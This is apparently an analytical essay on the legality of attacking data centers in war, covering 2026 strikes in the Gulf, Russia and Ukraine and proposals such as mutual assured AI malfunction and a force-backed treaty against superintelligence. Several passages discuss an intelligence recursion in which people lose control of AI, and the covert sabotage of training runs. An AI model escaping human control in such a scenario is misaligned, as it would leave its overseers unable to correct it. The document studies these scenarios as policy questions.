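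Judges have applied the proportionality rule to other shared infrastructure. In a case over Russian strikes on Ukraine's power grid, the International Criminal Court found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive even at installations that may have been military objectives, according to Newsday. This finding does not establish guilt. Long power cuts are also more predictably dangerous than cloud outages, so the finding would help a prosecutor most if the data center supported hospitals or water systems.

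The commander must also take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. That might mean attacking at night, when fewer people are at work, or choosing a smaller weapon or a different target. A cyber operation that cut off only the military user could reduce the harm further, if it were feasible and achieved the same result.

### A shared building with 10 percent military load

The sharpest dispute is over civilian servers inside a building that is a military objective. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single target, at least when no attack could hit one part without damaging the rest. They therefore don't count damage to its civilian contents when judging whether an attack is proportionate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does count it, because it considers the contents civilian objects.

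Suppose an enemy army runs its targeting software in one building, where the software makes up 10 percent of the load. Banks, shops and a hospital group account for the other 90 percent. Forty people work there by day and six at night.

| Item | American and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| The building | Military objective | Military objective |
| Servers that only civilians use | Do not count as civilian harm | Count as civilian harm |
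| Staff and neighbors | Count | Count |
| Foreseeable deaths from the loss of hospital records | Count | Count |
| A banking outage without physical consequences | Does not count | Does not count |
| Duty to spare the civilian servers if feasible | No | Yes |

Both views allow the commander to consider an attack, because 10 percent military use is enough for an effective contribution. Both also favor attacking at night. They differ on whether the commander must take the loss of civilian hardware into account. If this were a 50-megawatt AI site, Epoch AI's cost model would put its servers and network equipment at about $1.3 billion, and civilians would be using about $1.2 billion of it. On the American view, the commander can ignore the loss of that civilian share.

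How much this changes the decision depends on the military advantage. If the building ran the only copy of software guiding attacks that night, a commander could probably justify the strike under either view. If the enemy could move the software to another city within the hour, destroying $1.2 billion of civilian equipment would look excessive under the Red Cross view, but the American view might still permit the attack if few people were at risk.

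The building's layout matters too. If all the military servers were in one hall and the attacker could hit that hall alone, it would have to do so under the Red Cross view. Schmitt supports a minority position that goes further and treats the rest of such a building as a civilian object. But fire and water spread, as they did at Amazon's sites in the Gulf, so a missile strike will rarely damage only one hall.

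Cloud software also weakens the protection that the Red Cross view offers. Klonowska and Schmitt include the servers that an attacker could identify as solely for civilian use. If military and civilian jobs shared the same machines, very few servers might qualify, even if 90 percent of the load were civilian.

Luke Moffet and Alannah Travers, of Queen's University Belfast, are stricter than either view. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), they argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate even when an army is using it, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They rely partly on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. But the passage they cite concerns a hacker who disables a whole data center when a narrower cyberattack would work. A commander with only missiles may have no narrower option, in which case the ordinary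 test of excessive harm applies. Their argument is strongest where the attacker could have used a cyber operation instead.

### Were the strikes in the Gulf lawful?

Nobody has shown that any armed force was using the data centers struck in the Gulf, so doubt about whether they were military objectives has to be addressed before proportionality. Klonowska and Schmitt think that if a force was using them, it was more likely running AI than storing data, because AI in fast-moving operations benefits from computers close to the fighting. Either use by forces operating in the region would have made the sites military objectives.

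Iranian state television said the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Taken literally, this would be an admission that Iran attacked the data centers to find out what role they played, which the law forbids. The Intercept reported the same statement as an aim to highlight that role, so the apparent admission may be a result of translation. Iran's published list of targets is better evidence of how it chose them. According to SMEX, the Tasnim news agency argued that American companies became legitimate targets by supplying technology to the Israeli military. But the law requires a justification for attacking the particular buildings, not just the companies.

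Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt decline to give a verdict, but they say the strikes were unlawful unless armed forces were using the sites or were almost certain to use them later. On the public record the strikes look unlawful, since Iran has shown nothing that would overcome the presumption of civilian status. A war crime is harder to establish, because a court would need to know what Iranian commanders believed and what intelligence they had. Even less is known about the strikes on Tehran, and Moffet and Travers reach no conclusion about them.

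### Russia's and Ukraine's justifications

Russia and Ukraine defended their attacks in different ways, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions that both sets of strikes raise. On October 6, the Russian Defense Ministry said it had hit the Parkovy, Ukrtelecom, Giga and Podolsky data centers, which it said were used in the interests of Ukraine's armed forces (Sputnik, *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities*, 2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its report is evidence only of what Russia claimed.

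Russia at least made the right kind of claim, because it described what named sites were doing. But "in the interests of" could cover a targeting system or a telecom company that pays taxes, and the ministry did not specify which it meant. Another Russian description, quoted in the headline of Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox'* (2026), suggests that Russia also wanted to take the internet away from the public, which would not be a military advantage.

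Zelensky mainly explained the strikes as a response to Russian attacks. Retaliation doesn't make a civilian site a lawful target. Article 52(1) forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and it binds Ukraine whatever Russia does. Ukraine would have to show that each site was a military objective, and it barely tried to do so in its public statements. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) covers the Kaluga strike and several others on the same day. In the statements it reports, Ukraine linked the other targets to missiles or rocket fuel, but gave only the size of the Yandex site and the damage to it.

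Ukraine had used similar reasoning over the summer, when its drones hit more than twenty warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries. Zelensky said the warehouses supplied drone parts to the Russian military, but he also called the campaign "long-range sanctions". The legal researcher Davit Khachatryan objects in *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that sanctions apply to companies while the law of targeting applies to objects. The same objection can be made to hitting three Yandex sites within a week. Ukraine might have an answer if it had intelligence that Russian forces were using the supercomputers at Sasovo and Vladimir, but it is not enough that Russia could have used them.

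Maria Koleda reported for the Russian outlet ANNA News (2026) that Milanovic and Schmitt thought Ukraine's strikes might be unlawful because Ukraine had not confirmed any military use. This fits Ukraine's statements. But ANNA News is partisan, and its summary leaves out Russia's strikes, so it is a poor guide to what they concluded about both countries.

### Should data centers be off limits altogether?

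SMEX argues that data centers should not be lawful targets, because a strike can cut off schools, payments and hospitals and probably does far more civilian damage than it brings military advantage. Moffet and Travers also call such attacks "generally prohibited". They point to the rule that protects objects indispensable to the survival of civilians, such as water supplies, and argue that software now manages many of these.

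Schmitt is right that existing law allows some strikes on facilities that still serve civilians. A data center that runs an army's targeting software is a military objective, and its civilian customers matter only when the commander weighs harm and precautions. Treaties give special protection to a few kinds of site, including nuclear power plants and dams, but no treaty gives it to data centers.

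SMEX partly concedes this. It says that the balance of harm and advantage may change, and it urges governments and companies to separate military from civilian work so that data centers do not become lawful targets. Its position is more persuasive as a proposal for new law, or as a prediction that most strikes will fail the test. That prediction is plausible for large commercial clouds, which have many civilian users and military users who are hard to find, but much less plausible for a building that only the Pentagon uses.

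### The defender's duty to separate

A state that uses a data center for its forces must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that it could avoid data centers that serve civilians. South Korea built a separate center for its defense data, and they report that a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. A military that needs a commercial provider could use separate buildings, or the self-contained modular data centers that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If that is impossible, it could at least keep its work away from servers that run hospitals and banks.

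Moffet and Travers compare a shared cloud to a munitions factory in a residential area and would require physical separation. The actual duty is weaker because it requires only what is feasible. Israel argues that big technology companies offer computing that state-owned data centers cannot match, and a government can say that it would lose battles without that computing. But separation is more feasible before a war. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians later.

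Separating military servers from civilian ones makes civilians safer, but it also makes the government's own systems easier to find and bomb, because it removes the doubt that protects a shared site. That may be why the law has to require separation. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data center supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract is targetable. Amazon does not publish the locations of its Pentagon-only data centers.

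Even if a government ignores the duty, its enemy must still follow the rules and weigh the harm to the civilians whom the government put at risk. Those civilians include the technicians on site, whom the law protects unless they take a direct part in the fighting. UNIDIR asks whether running a dual-use data center could ever count as direct participation.

### Is data an object?

The test in Article 52(2) applies to objects. A server is an object, but lawyers disagree about whether data is one. If it is, destroying civilian data is itself civilian damage, and the customer records that Amazon and Yandex could not restore would count in the proportionality assessment. If data is not an object, only the broken hardware and any physical consequences count.

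The dispute over whether data counts as an object began with hacking. *Scenario 12*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Tallinn, covers operations that corrupt or delete military data, essential civilian data and propaganda. Lawyers who treat only tangible things as objects stay close to the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words. Their opponents reply that a state could then erase a country's land registry or tax records without legally attacking any object.

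The broader reading can also help an attacker. If data is an object, military data can be a military objective, and UNIDIR notes that this could expose the building that holds it to attack. But storing military data there would usually make the building a military objective anyway. Treating data as an object therefore does more to protect civilians than to help attackers, especially civilians who keep only one copy of their data.

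### Data centers in neutral states

Cloud customers often don't know which country their data is in. The Israeli military reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. In a war between states, an army could likewise depend on a data center in a country that was not fighting.

Traditionally, a neutral state's territory is inviolable, and in return the state must not let either side use it as a base. The Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality in land war makes an exception for communications. A neutral need not stop belligerents from using its telegraph and telephone cables, including private ones, as long as it treats both sides alike. A cloud company that only carries or stores messages seems similar to a cable operator, while one that runs targeting software seems more like the host of a command post. No treaty defines the boundary between them.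 If the neutral government cannot or will not end a prohibited use, many military lawyers think the other side may act against it after giving the government a chance to respond, though this view is contested.

Klonowska and Schmitt reason that neutrality did not resolve the Gulf cases because Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain itself started an armed conflict with each of them, so the ordinary targeting rules applied. Whether Iran had a right to attack either country is a separate question.

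### A site that only trains frontier models

A campus that trains frontier models and has no present military user is not a military objective by use. Earlier military work does not change this, since Klonowska and Schmitt say that having trained a model before it was deployed in a war is not enough.

The Intercept asked Kalpouzos about Amazon's site in Indiana, which helped train Anthropic's Claude, a model the American military reportedly used to speed up its airstrikes on Iran. Kalpouzos answered that the site's status depends on what it is doing at the time of the attack. If it is training the model that the military uses, for example to classify objects better, it could be targetable. The site could therefore become a military objective when a training run starts and stop being one when the run ends, and an attacker would struggle to tell from outside whether a run was under way.

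Under Schmitt's reading, a data center that does no military work can still be a target because of its "purpose", meaning its intended future use. This requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the site for military ends. Worst-case assumptions and the capacity for conversion are not enough, so a campus does not become a target just because its chips could one day train a weapon system.

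Alcala and Nasu argue that data centers may qualify as military objectives before any military use. In their view, military ownership of the equipment, or a contract for its military use, can be sufficient evidence that the enemy intends to use it militarily. They add that computers with exceptional processing power may qualify because an army could use them for tasks such as battlefield simulation, and they cite the nuclear weapons simulation on El Capitan, a US government supercomputer. By this reasoning, almost every frontier AI data center could be a candidate, although they also require a definite military advantage and warn against presuming that any such site is targetable.

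Their argument about contracts is stronger than the one about processing power. If a company signs a contract to train a model for an army at a particular campus, a commander has specific evidence of intended use, and Moffet and Travers also give such a contract as an example of purpose. An agreement to supply models to the Pentagon, like those of May 2026, is weaker evidence because it doesn't show which campus will do the work. El Capitan is a poor comparison for a commercial site because it belongs to a weapons laboratory and is already used for military work.

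A planner who wants to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence would also have to show that an attack offers a definite military advantage. The Pentagon's manual does not require the advantage to be immediate, but it excludes one that is "merely hypothetical or speculative". Delaying a model by six months would help militarily only if the rival's army would use the model and the model worked as feared, and researchers disagree about whether it would work that way. Evidence of a government program to build such a system for its armed forces would make the case much stronger. An attack on a commercial training run, based only on a general fear of where it might lead, should fail the test.

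In peacetime, an attacker would first need a legal basis for using force at all. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authority, and training a model is not an armed attack that would justify self-defense. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but a capability that may arrive in a year or two is not imminent in any ordinary sense. If a state struck anyway, it would start an armed conflict, and its commanders would have to follow the targeting rules from the first strike.

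## The case for holding data centers at risk

The law of war gives a state very little room to bomb a commercial training run over what the model might one day do. But some analysts want governments to hold such sites at risk, which means keeping the ability to destroy them and letting their owners know it. They disagree about the purpose of the threat. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want it to discourage any country from trying to dominate the others with AI. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wants the United States to decide in advance whether it would use force to stop China from reaching AGI first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want a worldwide ban on building it, backed by force.

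### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. At the time, Hendrycks was the director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

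A country close to superintelligence may gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, including the ability to cancel out every other country's nuclear forces, or it may lose control of its AI. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, which gives them a reason to sabotage the project first. The leading country can foresee this, so it has a reason not to try to build superintelligence.

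They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that each work about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think a recursion at full speed would very probably end with people losing control of the AI, and that a government afraid of losing the race might run that risk anyway.

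Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in" because frontier projects are hard to protect. Such a project needs a huge building that satellites can see, and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that burying the data center would make construction take three to five times as long and that the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. The operator would also struggle to cool the chips or add more later. Disloyal insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of digging. A rival could also threaten something unrelated to AI. On this view, states need to recognize that MAIM already applies to them, but they don't have to negotiate it.

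The attacks of 2026 support part of the case, since a campus in Texas is probably no sturdier than the Yandex sites that Ukraine shut down with drones. But the ease of wrecking a building is little evidence of whether a government at peace would dare to do it to a nuclear power.

The paper describes an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly serious attacks. The table lists each step and what the target would probably notice.

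| Step | What the attacker does | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival's AI developers are doing | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoils the work, so that the finished model disappoints | A failure that might be an accident |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts a data center or its power supply by hacking | An attack, though perhaps not whose |
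| Physical attack | Strikes data centers or the power plants that supply them | An attack, and usually whose |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many sites, or threatens targets unrelated to AI | The start of a wider war |

Hendrycks and colleagues call physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and urge governments to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects so that missiles remain a last resort. They also recommend steps to keep the standoff stable. Each side should explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that a rival doesn't mistake sabotage for the start of a war. Companies should build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Governments should keep AI chips from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might not respond to deterrence. States should also agree not to fortify their data centers, following the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile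 Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

Recent construction and fighting have made two of these steps harder. Most of the large AI data centers under construction in the United States are close to a city. And since the strikes in the Gulf and Russia, owners have had good reasons unrelated to superintelligence to want air defenses and thicker walls. A rival might be unable to tell a shelter against cheap drones from the first stage of a fortress.

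Hendrycks and colleagues also argue against two other policies. The first is for the United States to build superintelligence in a single government project, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, has suggested. They argue that China would see the compound from space and would not wait for the project to succeed. The second is a voluntary halt to AI development once systems become dangerous. They expect this to fail because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped.

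### Whether rivals can see enough to be deterred

Under MAD, a country knows when to retaliate because a nuclear explosion is hard to miss. Under MAIM, the trigger is progress in research, and satellite images won't show whether a site's chips are answering customers' questions or running an intelligence recursion. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Stokes allows that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable".

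A government with poor information could miss a real bid for dominance, since a company could run automated research on the same chips that serve its customers. It could also sabotage an ordinary commercial data center out of fear, which would hurt many countries because people all over the world use models that run on a few American campuses. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania with RAND, covers a debate about whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. The ambiguous period is a particular problem for MAIM, because that is when governments would have to decide whether to attack.

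Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage is a way to get better information, because a country that fears an attack has a reason to let inspectors in and prove that its site only serves customers. They suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting, reading a company's code on site and reporting only whether the company has kept its promises. A human inspector would learn trade secrets in the process. They call the technology "speculative but increasingly plausible". Their answer is good if inspections come early. It also brings MAIM much closer to the negotiated agreements it was supposed to make unnecessary, though they would probably accept that, since they object mainly to agreements with no force behind them.

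Deciding what counts as too much progress is harder still. The paper gives no number or test for a "destabilizing" project, and its table of AI problems lists defining escalation thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one with no clear boundary or final solution. Vague thresholds can be useful. Nuclear powers often blur their red lines so that opponents will stay well back from them, and a cautious AI company might also stay well back from a vague limit. But the company would give up money and market position by doing so, while a nuclear power loses little by staying away from another's red line. Companies also automate research gradually, so each step toward a full recursion can look like the one before it. A rival might never see a moment that clearly justified an attack, or might see such moments often.

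Covert sabotage can't deter people who don't know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. That helps an attacker who only wants to slow a project down. But if the target mistakes sabotage for a software bug, it will fix the problem and carry on. If it mistakes a bug for sabotage, it may retaliate against a country that did nothing. In discussing cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure, Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that attacks that are hard to trace make conflict between great powers more likely.

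MAIM's defenders can find some support in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. This fits the claim that sabotage is the default, but it fits the hope that the default will be a calm standoff much less well, because in the game the sabotage happens and both sides end up poorer. A single round is a crude model of a rivalry that will last for years, and the paper later adds repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes.

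The analogy with MAD is weakest at the top of the escalation ladder. Under MAD, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack has devastated it, when it has little left to lose, whereas MAIM requires it to threaten to attack a nuclear power that has not attacked anyone. Its rival knows that this threat might be a bluff. "Superintelligence Strategy" avoids much of this difficulty by expecting cyberattacks to be enough, so its case depends heavily on that expectation. If engineers got good at detecting and repairing the damage, the attacker would have to choose between missiles and giving up.

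*Superintelligence Strategy* recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. These cases are good evidence that serious people consider preventive attack when a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, but they do little to show that a government would attack. The United States never did, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If superpowers generally chose to live with a rival's nuclear weapons, they might choose to live with its AI as well. Hendrycks and colleagues would say that superintelligence is worse, because a second nuclear power can still be deterred and a country with a strategic monopoly can't. MAIM depends mainly on whether a government would believe that firmly enough to risk a nuclear war, and the government would have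 to decide before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, do not want the standoff to last for decades. They expect a country that wants the benefits of better AI to open its sites to verification so that it can build in peace. MAIM looks most useful as a reason to negotiate, since a government can take the possibility of sabotage seriously without knowing exactly what would prompt a rival to carry it out.

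### Stopping China from reaching AGI first

Stokes considers what the United States should do if deterrence is too late or was never in place. In his report, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026, he assumes that AGI is about to arrive or already exists and examines how that would change the competition between the United States and China. He calls his method informed speculation and does not forecast when AGI will arrive.

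Two of his nine recommendations are about stopping a Chinese lead or catching up with it. He says Washington should run a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene", and should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. His more conventional recommendations include better technical tracking of what goes into AGI, keeping American chips and money out of China's AI development, and diplomatic channels with both allies and Beijing. He does not mention bombing in the executive summary or the recommendations.

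The passages about bombing became public mainly through the press. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a country behind in the race could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", either by sending people in or by hacking. Stokes also writes that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions". Wilkins presents this as a plan to flatten the competition, which is stronger than anything in the recommendations.

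蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, covers the report and further remarks Stokes made at an online event in early September. It lists military strikes among the report's options. According to the article, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. He discussed measures ranging from diplomacy, espionage and hacking to physical strikes on the Chinese data centers that train and run AGI. He also acknowledged that strikes could draw the United States and China into a full-scale war.

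On this evidence, Stokes wants the government to study the option of a strike but has not called for one. That is reasonable, because officials who have never thought about the question would have to improvise in a crisis, and a careful study might well persuade them that a strike would fail. RAND has already done something similar. Its *Infinite Potential* describes six exercises in which participants advised a simulated president after American intelligence reported that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. A real president would be unlikely to receive such specific intelligence about a rival's decision, budget and deadline.

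Stokes's findings make a strike harder to justify. He concludes that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and this might not work. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. If he is right on both points, an American president would be risking nuclear war to delay an advantage that China might not be seeking and might never gain. The case for a strike needs something closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which whoever gets there first can overwhelm everyone else.

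Timing is also a problem. American officials could not be sure that China was about to reach AGI until it had done so, and after that China could copy the model weights to other sites. Officials would have to act between getting reliable warning and the first backup, an interval that could be very short or might not exist. A strike in that interval would cause some delay, and its length would depend on what else China had. The Pentagon surely knows more about Chinese sites than the public does, but it would have to know nearly everything to be confident of hitting the right buildings.

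Stokes's think tank, CNAS, had earlier been more cautious. A December 2025 commentary placed military preemption at one extreme of the AGI debate and an AGI "Manhattan Project" at the other, and recommended humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible (CNAS, 2025). Stokes doesn't dispute this uncertainty, but his answer to it is to prepare for more of the possible outcomes.

### How Hartung and Hu Xijin replied

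William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, rejected the idea. According to 蕃新聞, he warned that attacking Chinese data centers because they might be used for AGI would risk a war between two nuclear powers, and called it extremely reckless. Stokes admits the danger of war. Hartung's other objection is that the attack would target a building for what somebody might do there in the future, and the law of war likewise excludes speculative military advantage.

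The best-known reply in China came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state tabloid Global Times who still has a large online audience. On September 4, Hu wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and respond first by striking American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region. He thinks this would not be enough, and that China should also hit the American mainland, for example with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. Hu estimates the cost at a few hundred million yuan, which China could easily afford. He also urges China to pass 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as quickly as possible. The Pentagon expects it to do so by 2030.

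Hu wrote as a private citizen and said that neither country's officials discuss such showdowns in public, so the article isn't evidence of Chinese policy. But it casts doubt on one assumption behind MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know the escalation ladder so well that an attack on a data center cannot be misread as something larger. Hu argues that China should deliberately treat such an attack as something larger, because the United States would attack only if it expected China not to hit back. This is also deterrence, but here the threat of retaliation protects the data centers.

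The conventional missile is the most dangerous part of the proposal. American warning systems could detect and track it, but nobody in Washington could tell from its flight whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear. The president would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether China had begun a nuclear attack. Hu presumably thinks this prospect would keep the Americans from striking at all, and it might. If it didn't, China's first reply in a conflict over data centers could bring the two countries very close to nuclear war.

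Hartung's and Hu's objections apply most strongly to physical strikes. Neither addresses whether China would respond the same way to a quiet cyberattack that spoiled a training run. Stokes may be right that it wouldn't, since governments have tolerated a lot of hacking without going to war. But such a mild operation probably wouldn't stop a determined program for long.

Discussing strikes at that moment also had a diplomatic drawback. As 蕃新聞 notes, the two governments were then preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, planned for mid-September. Stokes had recommended such talks in the same list as the exercise on intervening. A government can do both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated arms limits and kept their war plans, but a Chinese negotiator would be entitled to ask how the Americans intended to use the information from inspections.

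### Using force to enforce a ban

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In 2025 he and Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If that is true, no country would gain by building it first. MIRI's researchers and the book's website have since set out how a ban might work.

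*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. The halt would therefore have to cover every country, potentially for decades, until researchers learned how to make superintelligence safe.

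The agreement would limit the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Some widely used models needed more than the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, so most data centers would stay open.

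Enforcement would begin with the chips. Frontier AI takes thousands of specialized, expensive chips that only a few companies make, so the coalition would find the existing ones, track the new ones and check how they were used. It would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same computing power. Countries that refused to cooperate would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. The last measure listed is to "disrupt ASI [artificial superintelligence] development if needed".

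*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, spells out what disruption could mean. The drafters say that they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration. The treaty would create an agency modeled on the bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical facilities. The agency would supervise any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. An unsupervised cluster at that limit, running at full capacity, would need about a week to reach the 10^22 threshold in the paper by Scher and colleagues and about two years to reach 10^24. Colossus 2 in Memphis, with roughly 92,000 times as much compute, could in theory pass 10^24 in about eleven minutes.

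A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, due within five days. The agency's executive council could also order an inspection by majority vote, and the inspected country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The council would have 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and no member would have a veto.

Article XII deals with "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to, a member state may act to stop it. The means include cyber operations, seizing chips, and military attacks on AI hardware and the facilities that support it. Several conditions apply:

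- Force is a last resort. Except in an emergency, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council must come first.
- The response must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- The attacker may not use it to take territory, change a government or pursue wider military aims.
- It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
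- It must stop once the agency certifies that the threat is over.

Other members promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. A member can begin one without the executive council's permission, but the council reviews each action and can penalize a state that went too far.

The drafters admit that a treaty could leave all this unsaid, as similar ones often do. They spell it out because they regard the threat as essential to the treaty and because written conditions might prevent abuse. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they think governments will break treaties that are not backed by force. The draft improves on MAIM because rules based on chip counts and measurements of training runs are far easier to apply than a rule against "destabilizing" projects, and because inspectors would have a right to enter the data centers.

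Exceeding a numerical limit is a clear violation, but it isn't necessarily dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and they set the limits low on purpose. Under the draft treaty, unauthorized development above the limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company that secretly trained a slightly oversized medical model would fall under the same article as a government seeking world domination. The proportionality requirement should rule out bombing the company. But each member would judge the evidence for itself and act before the review, and a government that wanted to cripple a competitor's AI industry could probably find a breach to cite.

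The drafters' legal argument is also thin. They extend the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter to preemptive action against superintelligence. But training a model is not an armed attack, and the Charter overrides other treaties that conflict with it. Countries that joined might be said to have agreed in advance to attacks on their own territory, though lawyers would dispute this. Countries that stayed out would have agreed to nothing, yet Article XII applies to them too. The safest legal route would be a Security Council resolution, but any of the five permanent members could veto action against itself.

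Nuclear retaliation is a more serious obstacle than the law. A great power would be least likely to keep its promise not to retaliate when its most valuable industrial sites were on fire, which is when the promise would matter most. A nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not have made the promise at all. The drafters cite as precedents the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025, and Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons program, but in each case countries with nuclear weapons were acting against a country without them.

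The drafters' best answer is that superintelligence would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else, so leaders who understood this would not want to cheat or go to war to defend a country that had. This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts the premise, but experts disagree widely about the premise. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and argue that even this would justify a halt. A leader who believed that figure might instead decide that the risk was worth taking to avoid losing to a rival, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. The more leaders reason this way, the more the treaty depends on force and the more dangerous that force becomes.

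Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that under one the United States would lose its lead and the world would lose some useful AI. If the United States and China both joined in good faith, enforcement would be fairly credible, because the remaining violators would mostly be weaker states that depend on imported chips. Sanctions and a chip embargo might be enough to stop them, with a strike held in reserve. If either the United States or China cheated, the other would have better evidence than under MAIM, from its own inspectors, but would face the same choice about whether to attack a nuclear power.

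## The case for agreeing not to attack data centers

A threat to destroy a rival's data centers deters only if the rival believes it, and carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war that neither side wants. Under a non-attack agreement, each state instead promises not to attack a defined class of the other's sites. As of early December 2026, no states have signed such an agreement for data centers, and no government appears to have formally proposed one, at the United Nations or elsewhere. Stratheia's *The Algorithm Has No Geneva Convention*, an opinion article by Aleena Saif Ullah of the University of the Punjab, adds that no agreement limits how armed forces use commercial cloud, and that no existing mechanism could establish whether a given site is doing military work. The closest proposals deal with hacking, so anyone drafting a promise about drones and missiles would start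 almost from nothing.

### What states would gain

The civilian argument starts from the outages of 2026. Mohamad Najem, the director of SMEX, calls data centers "as strategic as the electric grid or sewage systems". That overstates their importance for now, since a city can manage for a week without Yandex far more easily than without water.

Still, Najem's comparison points to a gap in the law. The proportionality rule gives little weight to the loss of services such as payments. An agreement could protect those services.

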